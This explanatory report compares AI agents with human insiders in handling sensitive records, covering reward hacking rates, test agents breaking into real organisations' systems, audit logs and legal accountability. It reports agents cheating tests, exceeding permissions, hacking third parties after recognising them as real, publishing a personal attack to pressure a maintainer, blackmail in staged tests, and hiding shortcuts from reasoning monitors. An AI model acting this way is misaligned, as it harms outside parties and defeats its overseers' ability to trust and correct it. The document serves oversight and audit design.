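Researchers have measured cheating more systematically. They call it reward hacking when an agent passes the check on its work without doing the work properly. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which each cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, at 0.8%. Faisal reports 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but sells private ones to developers.

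An agent can cheat without opening any record it shouldn't see. If it marks a registration hold as resolved without contacting the bursar, it deceives the adviser but doesn't violate anyone's privacy. It can also misuse records while working honestly, such as by reading every aid file in the college to give a more thorough answer. A university that chose its agent by cheating score alone might therefore pick one that does excellent work but reads far more records than it needs.

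A model's cheating score is also a poor guide to how easily it can be hijacked. The newest Gemini models resisted hidden instructions better than most, but Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs. The seven lowest cheating scores all belonged to OpenAI and Anthropic models.

The two offences overlap when a task comes with limits. Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as cheating. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was using. UK AISI also counts an agent as cheating if it goes beyond the scope of its task or does something the rules expressly forbid. A high rate of cheating on tests like these is a bad sign for any organisation that relies on a written policy to keep an agent out of files its login can open.

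How often agents cheat also depends on their surroundings. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When that record was empty and the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated. Among agents that had seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat they saw, 34% still cheated.

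The habit carried over to new work. On a different problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen nothing. Vaid studied cheating, not the reading of private files, but many office agents also work from shared notes. If one agent's unnecessary look at an aid file appears in those notes as a normal step, others may repeat it, and testing one agent alone would not reveal this.

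### Agents that left their test environments

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how, in July 2026, agents in a cybersecurity test, running with reduced safeguards, got onto the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were largely trying to cheat by finding answers to test problems they couldn't solve. They obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data, and some copied private test material into a public dataset. They also gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

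In part of the incident, the agents misused access that OpenAI had given them. They were allowed to use an internal service to install software, and they used it to exchange messages and reach the internet. Some wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorized, but the attack went ahead. OpenAI calls the behaviour misaligned. One of its teams had seen some of the early signs in late May, but the leaders who dealt with a related outage in July did not know what those signs meant. OpenAI traced the intrusion on July 20, disclosed its involvement the next day, and later isolated the model mainly responsible and delayed other training. The incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data.

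The disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that a review of 141,006 runs found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, Claude Opus 4.7 took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems before the hosting site removed it about an hour later. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to reach by July 30 had not noticed the intrusions.

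These cases began more as error than as misalignment. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration made this false. An employee who broke into a real company during what the employer called a drill would have a decent excuse. That excuse does not cover Opus 4.7, which continued in all four of its runs after recognising that the target was real. A newer research model stopped when it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic takes this as a hopeful sign but cautions that three incidents are not a controlled comparison.

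In *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, Muncaster (2026) reported on August 5 that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had also attacked "real people and organizations" during tests by UK AISI. Stokel-Walker, in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*, describes the agents' conduct as both deceptive and unauthorized.

All of these agents were taking tests, mostly of their ability to hack, and the OpenAI and Anthropic agents lacked some of the safeguards that customers' agents have. An agent that prepares insurance forms has much less reason to try to break into another company's systems. But agents have misbehaved in ordinary use too. Lynch and colleagues describe a case in which a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack on him to try to make him reverse the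 decision.

*Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. It excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Twenty-four of the cases come from public documents, and the compilers believe that most of those happened in real use. In 25 of the 44, the agent both exceeded its task and tried to conceal something. The list relies mainly on what companies chose to publish, so it shows that such incidents happen but not how often.

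### Comparing agents with human insiders

A 2.87% hijacking rate or a 4.1% cheating rate can't be compared directly with figures for human insiders. The hijacking rate is a share of attacks and the cheating rate is a share of test runs, while figures for people usually count the incidents that organisations discovered, often per company or per year. There is also no human rate to compare with Anthropic's 96% blackmail rate, because nobody routinely puts employees through repeated staged tests in which blackmailing a manager is the only way to keep their job.

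Misconduct is also easier to detect in tests of agents, because testers can search an agent's whole transcript, while a hospital may never learn that an employee read a neighbour's chart. This difference makes people look better than they are. Outside the laboratory, agents' misconduct may also go unnoticed. The victims in the Anthropic case had noticed nothing, and when an agent uses a borrowed login, its errors are recorded under somebody else's name.

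The amount of work also matters, because an agent that makes fewer errors per request than a clerk can still cause more incidents. Suppose a clerk handles 30 requests a day and sends one in 3,000 to the wrong place, while an agent handles 3,000 a day and misdirects one in 30,000. The clerk causes an incident every 100 working days and the agent causes one every ten. But it would take 100 clerks to do the agent's work, and together they would cause an incident every day. A hospital replacing those clerks should therefore prefer the agent, but a hospital adding an agent to do work nobody did before would have more incidents.

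Even a per-request comparison doesn't account for flaws that agents share, which can make their errors cluster. An average over a month with few errors could therefore make an agent look safer than it is.

A fair comparison would give staff and agents the same invented charts, requests and rules, and have the same reviewers count what each opened and sent. Many employers already send their staff fake phishing emails, and they could similarly plant harmless hidden instructions in an agent's documents. These tests would measure hijacking and error fairly well but reveal much less about misalignment, because routine insurance forms give neither a clerk nor an agent much reason to act against the hospital.

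## Whether audit and sanctions can hold agents to account

Tests before deployment can't rule out every kind of misuse, so access rules also depend on audit and sanctions afterwards. An organisation can log an agent's activity in far more detail than an employee's, but it can't threaten the agent with losing a job.

### What keeps human insiders in line

The rules for classified information contain the fullest official list of measures. The U.S. Government's *National Insider Threat Policy* (2012) requires agencies to run programmes that deter cleared employees from becoming threats, detect those who do, and limit the damage. In the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Insider Threat Guide* (2024), the National Insider Threat Task Force explains how to meet the policy's standards.

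Cleared employees must take awareness training within 30 days of starting work or gaining access, and again every year. The training covers how adversaries recruit insiders, how to recognise worrying behaviour and how to report it. Employees also sign an agreement acknowledging that the agency may monitor them on any of its networks and use what it finds against them in a criminal, security or administrative proceeding. A banner on the network repeats the warning. The task force also relies on colleagues, because in past espionage cases some had noticed suspicious conduct but mentioned it only after the arrest.

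CISA's general guidance for organisations also covers departures. According to Security Today, the September 2026 revision recommends that employers remove a dismissed person's physical and remote access according to risk, recover equipment and prevent unescorted entry to the building.

Audit and sanctions don't work especially well on people. SecureWorld cites industry research in which 77% of organisations had lost data through insiders in the previous 18 months. CISA cites research in which insider incidents took an average of 81 days to contain. Pistillo and colleagues note that some human insiders hid their actions for decades. So agents don't have to meet a very high standard to be as accountable as staff.

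### What each measure becomes for an agent

| Measure | What it does for a person | Nearest counterpart for an agent | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Teaches duties and warning signs | Written instructions, and training and testing of the model | Confidence that the lesson lasts through a long task |
| Signed agreement | Gives notice and removes the excuse of ignorance | The vendor's contract and the user's own agreement | Any promise from the party that reads the file |
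| Logs tied to a name | Help catch misuse and discourage it | A separate identity and a record of each step | Most of the discouragement |
| Colleagues' reports | Catch conduct that logs miss | Monitoring software or a second agent | An independent view, if both agents share a model |
| Dismissal or prosecution | Makes misuse costly | Suspension, narrower permissions or retraining | The fear of punishment |
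| Removal of access on leaving | Ends the opportunity | Revoked keys and stopped tasks | Certainty that no copy or sub-agent still has access |

The rule files that agents load when they start work are the counterpart to employee training, but they are weaker than they look. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites a study in which between 84% and 96% of the security rules in such files had no matching control in the surrounding software, so nothing would stop an agent that ignored them. Agents also condense the earlier part of a long task to save space, and can lose instructions that an employee would rarely forget within a day. In another test the paper cites, the condensed versions kept on average only 17% of the constraints the user had set.

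Punishment deters people because they foresee it and want to avoid it, but there is little reason to think the same motive keeps an agent from opening a file. Warning an agent about monitoring might still change what it does. In Anthropic's experiment, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail much less often when it wrote that it was being evaluated. But an agent that behaves well only when it appears to be under observation will be least reliable where monitoring has gaps.

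ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend scoring how far an agent can be trusted, lowering the score after anomalous behaviour, and restricting its permissions automatically. This is the closest thing to workplace discipline, but it protects the records by limiting what the agent can do, without giving it a motive to behave. A developer can also retrain the model against a particular kind of misuse. If this works, it corrects every agent built on the new version.

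Punishment in the ordinary sense has to fall on the user, the deployer or the vendor. It can still help if it reaches someone who could have prevented the misuse. A hospital that expects a fine has a reason to narrow its agents' permissions. A nurse who used an approved agent as the hospital instructed could have done little to prevent misuse, and disciplining her would mainly teach other nurses not to report the agent's mistakes.

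### Removing an agent's access

An organisation can suspend an agent in seconds, but finding everything that has to stop is harder. Several copies of the agent may be running with the same key, and each may have started sub-agents. If an agent that checks registration holds overnight has started 20 sub-agents, each with its own fifteen-minute token, those tokens may keep working for up to fifteen minutes after the organisation disables the parent's key. An agent using an adviser's login may also have a session that stays open after the adviser changes the password.

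ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that agents may start sub-agents or pass work along a chain in ways that operators do not always see, and operators can't revoke access they don't know about. A deployer would be wise to make each token depend on the one above it, so that cancelling the adviser's original grant cancels the rest.

Noticing the problem will usually take longer than stopping the agent. The six agencies observe that agents can work faster than people can monitor them. An agent that opens one chart every two seconds will open 1,800 in an hour, so a hospital that reviews its logs once a week could miss the problem until the agent has opened about 300,000 charts.

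Agents do have one advantage over departing staff, because a deployer can delete an agent's notes but can't erase a dismissed employee's memory of the files. If a vendor hosts the agent, the deployer also has to get the vendor and the model provider to delete their copies, and trust that they did.

### What each regime requires organisations to record

HIPAA sets the most complete duties for civilian records. A hospital must give each user a unique identifier, record and examine activity in systems that hold electronic patient information, and regularly review records such as audit logs. It must also train its workforce, apply sanctions to members who break its policies, and document both. The sanctions rule covers only workforce members, so it applies to the clerk who runs an agent but not to the agent.

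HIPAA doesn't list the fields that an audit entry must contain, so a log that mixes an agent's entries with a nurse's might still comply. Patients can't easily check who has read their charts. They can ask for an account of certain disclosures, but it leaves out those made for treatment, hospital operations or payment, such as a request for insurance to cover a back scan.

FERPA requires less record-keeping. A school must record which parties request or receive a student's records and their legitimate interest in them, and the student may inspect that record. But 34 CFR 99.32(d) exempts disclosures to school officials. A vendor that qualifies as a school official could have its agent read the same aid file every night for a year without a single entry in that record. FERPA doesn't separately require an access log, but a university has good reason to keep one, because it would otherwise have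 trouble showing that officials open only the records they have a legitimate interest in.

According to the National Counterintelligence and Security Center, monitoring on classified networks must cover every device that holds or accesses national security information. It must be able to raise alerts and to capture keystrokes, screens, the full content of applications such as email and chat, and copies of files. Ordinary audit logs cover events such as logons, file openings, exports and attempts to disable the log, and the center warns agencies not to treat them as a substitute for this monitoring.

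Its glossary defines a user as an "individual or (system) process acting on behalf of an individual", so an agent working for an analyst counts as a user. It does not count as an insider, because the 2012 policy defines an insider as a person. An agency can therefore monitor the agent under existing guidance without deciding whether it should be an insider. But the required monitoring tools fit people better. An agent types nothing and may have no screen, so software on the analyst's computer might capture only a one-line request and the final answer, and miss the 200 files the agent opens on a server. The agency would instead need to capture the messages between the agent, the model and the tools the agent uses.

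Detailed monitoring also creates a second set of sensitive records, because a full transcript of an agent's work on patient charts contains much of what was in the charts. Some government programmes assign people to review the analysts who do the monitoring, and hospitals that keep full transcripts may need to do the same.

### What a borrowed login hides

In this invented log, an agent uses an adviser's account to find out why student 4471 can't register:

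| Time | User | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02:11 | adviser17 | Opened registration record, student 4471 |
| 10:02:14 | adviser17 | Opened billing record, student 4471 |
| 10:02:16 | adviser17 | Opened aid file, student 4471 |
| 10:02:19 | adviser17 | Opened aid file, student 4417 |

Nobody had asked about student 4417. The agent may have opened the file because it swapped two digits or followed an instruction hidden in an email. Or the adviser may have opened it, either by mistake while the agent was working or out of curiosity about a neighbour's child. The university should respond differently in each case, but it cannot tell from the log which one occurred. The speed of the entries suggests software, but an adviser with several windows open could produce something similar.

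A borrowed login also makes it harder to hold the adviser to account. One purpose of a log is non-repudiation, meaning that people can't credibly deny what they did. Once an agent shares the account, the adviser can blame the agent for anything, including files the adviser opened out of curiosity. NIST asks how to achieve non-repudiation for agents and tie their actions back to a human's authorization. Neither is possible if the records system can't tell the agent from the adviser.

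An adequate entry for the last action would contain:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Hold-checking agent, version 12, run 883 |
| User | adviser17 |
| Task | Find out why student 4471 can't register |
| Authority relied on | Adviser's standing right to read aid files; no approval for this file |
| Record read | Aid file, student 4417 |
| Where the data went | Model provider and the agent's notes; no email sent |

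A reviewer can now see that the record doesn't match the task and that the adviser's broad standing access right made the mistake possible. The university also knows where to have the information deleted. It still doesn't know why the agent opened the file, so the entry should identify the text that led the agent to open it, whether that was the adviser's request, a billing record or a student's email.

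The authority field is easy to get wrong. Shah and Kathrotia describe research in which agents that retried a step, or resumed after a crash, acted on a single approval several times. The entry should therefore identify the particular approval and how many times the agent has used it. Many existing logs record far less. Researchers who replayed past agent runs through a monitoring program found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. The program caught most attacks but also flagged 29.3% of harmless runs, partly because it couldn't determine which actions someone had approved.

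### Logs that show tampering

A log is poor evidence if the agent can edit it. ASD's ACSC and its partners advise organisations to deny agents write access to logs and to require human approval before any log entries are deleted. A tamper-evident log helps detect changes that get past these controls.

The usual method is a hash chain. A hash is a short fingerprint that software computes from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different one. Each log entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If somebody alters entry 40 to remove a student's name, its hash no longer matches the copy in entry 41. They could change entry 41 as well, but then entry 42 wouldn't match, and so on to the end of the log.

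Someone who controls the whole log could alter an entry and recompute every hash to hide the change. That person might well work for the deployer, since a hospital facing a fine has more reason than its agent to falsify the record. Keeping a copy of the latest hash where the deployer can't alter it makes such changes much harder to hide. The Agent Flight Recorder, a logging system, can publish these hashes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial workloads, it detected edited, deleted and reordered entries and added about 48 microseconds per event.

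A hash chain shows only that nobody has changed the log since the software wrote it, and the log may have been wrong or incomplete from the start. Shah and Kathrotia, who work at Google, tried to fix this for long tasks. In their design, the software around the model writes each entry, because the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The software makes an entry whenever information moves, such as when the agent reads a document, saves a note, condenses its history, calls a tool or hands work to a sub-agent.

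The test used 240 multi-step runs, half of them harmless and half with planted faults. The faults included hidden instructions with forged source labels, reused approvals and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions.

| Type of log | Faulty runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Faulty runs traced to the right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard activity trace | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
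| New log, fixed checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| New log, with model-based checks | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The new log exposed 118 of the 120 faulty runs, while a log of tool calls exposed 20. When Shah and Kathrotia removed the information about where each piece of text came from, the rate of correct tracing fell from 98.3% to 48.3%, which is good evidence that a log should include this information. The entries averaged 524 bytes, so a thousand of them take up about half a megabyte, although archived screenshots would need far more space.

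The 98.3% figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the researchers planted faults at the same points their software was watching. A real attacker would look for a route that the software doesn't record, and Shah and Kathrotia acknowledge that such routes remain an open problem, as does flooding the log with events. They also assume that the operator is honest. The poor results for ordinary logs are more worrying, since many organisations are likely to have logs closer to these.

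### An agent's written reasoning as evidence

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and investigators would like to treat it as a statement of intent. NIST asks how agents could log their intent as well as their actions, and ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend flagging differences between what an agent states it will do and what it does. Such text can be revealing, as in the Hugging Face incident, where some of OpenAI's agents wrote that their attack was probably unauthorized.

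An agent's written reasoning is much less useful as proof of innocence. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google described a training run in which a penalty meant to discourage shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not mentioning the ones it takes. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, which looked like an improvement, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

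The result complicates the idea of sanctions for agents. If an agent writes that it opened an extra aid file to be thorough, and its successor is trained not to write such things, the successor might still open the file but not mention it. The university would then lose its best clue. Penalties should therefore depend on which files the records system shows the agent opened, not on what the agent admitted. The 11.2% figure also shows that some shortcuts went unmentioned even before the accidental penalty had its effect, so a clean transcript was never complete evidence of good conduct.

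A reviewer can still treat the agent's reasoning as a lead. If the agent wrote that a student told it by email to open file 4417, the reviewer can look for the email. If there is no such email, or the log shows that the agent opened the file before reading the email, the explanation is wrong.

### Who answers when an agent oversteps

The law has to choose between the user, the deployer and the vendor, and it can hold more than one of them responsible.

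The user's responsibility depends mostly on what they knew and did. An adviser who asks an approved agent a proper question has done nothing wrong if the agent opens the wrong file. An adviser who connects an unapproved agent, or approves its requests without reading them, is easier to blame. The executive order on classified information allows sanctions for negligent as well as deliberate disclosure, so an analyst who carelessly gives an agent the means to send out a secret file could be sanctioned.

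The deployer is usually the easiest party to hold responsible because it already has the legal duties. HIPAA's civil penalties rise with the organisation's fault, from violations it could not reasonably have known about to wilful neglect, and don't depend on an agent's state of mind. A hospital could argue that it had been diligent if it kept good logs and read them, but would struggle to do so if it never checked them.

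If the vendor is a business associate, it answers directly to the government under HIPAA. Otherwise, it is held to account mainly through its contract. HIPAA also makes a hospital liable for violations by a business associate that is its agent in the older legal sense of a person or company that acts on another's behalf and under its control. HHS says the main test is whether the hospital has the right to control how the company does the work. A hospital that keeps close control over a vendor's AI agent protects its patients better but is also more likely to be liable for what the vendor does, which gives it an incentive to keep less control.

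FERPA has a sanction that resembles removing an insider's access. If a company improperly passes on student records, the Department of Education can bar the school from giving that company access to more records for at least five years. The ban would matter far more to a vendor than to any agent, and it does not cover an agent that reads too much but sends nothing on.

Accountability is harder to establish when several agents share a task. In a scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, planning, retrieval and execution agents together wrongly approve a payment or update a record, and nobody can work out which component caused the error. Shah and Kathrotia cite a mathematical analysis of teams of people and agents which found that, past a certain level of combined autonomy and feedback, no rule for attributing outcomes can satisfy four basic requirements of accountability at once. Better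 audits can't fix this without limits on autonomy. But a legal rule can make the deployer answer for the whole system without identifying the faulty component, and leave the deployer to recover its losses from vendors. The six agencies advise organisations to settle legal accountability and ownership of the risk in their policies before anything goes wrong.

No court or regulator appears to have ruled on an AI agent that exceeded its access to records under FERPA, HIPAA or the classification rules. The nearest decisions attribute the software's actions to people or companies. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares, and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The Ninth Circuit treated Perplexity's Assistant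 as a tool, but found that the customer, not Perplexity, was gaining access to Amazon.

An older HIPAA case deals more directly with borrowed logins. In 2017, Memorial Healthcare System, a hospital group in Florida, paid $5.5 million to settle with HHS after somebody used a former employee's login at an affiliated doctor's office to open patient records daily for a year. The breach through that login alone affected about 80,000 people. HHS faulted the group for failing to review and end users' access and to check its activity logs regularly. A hospital that lets agents work under nurses' names and never reads the logs could face much the same charge.
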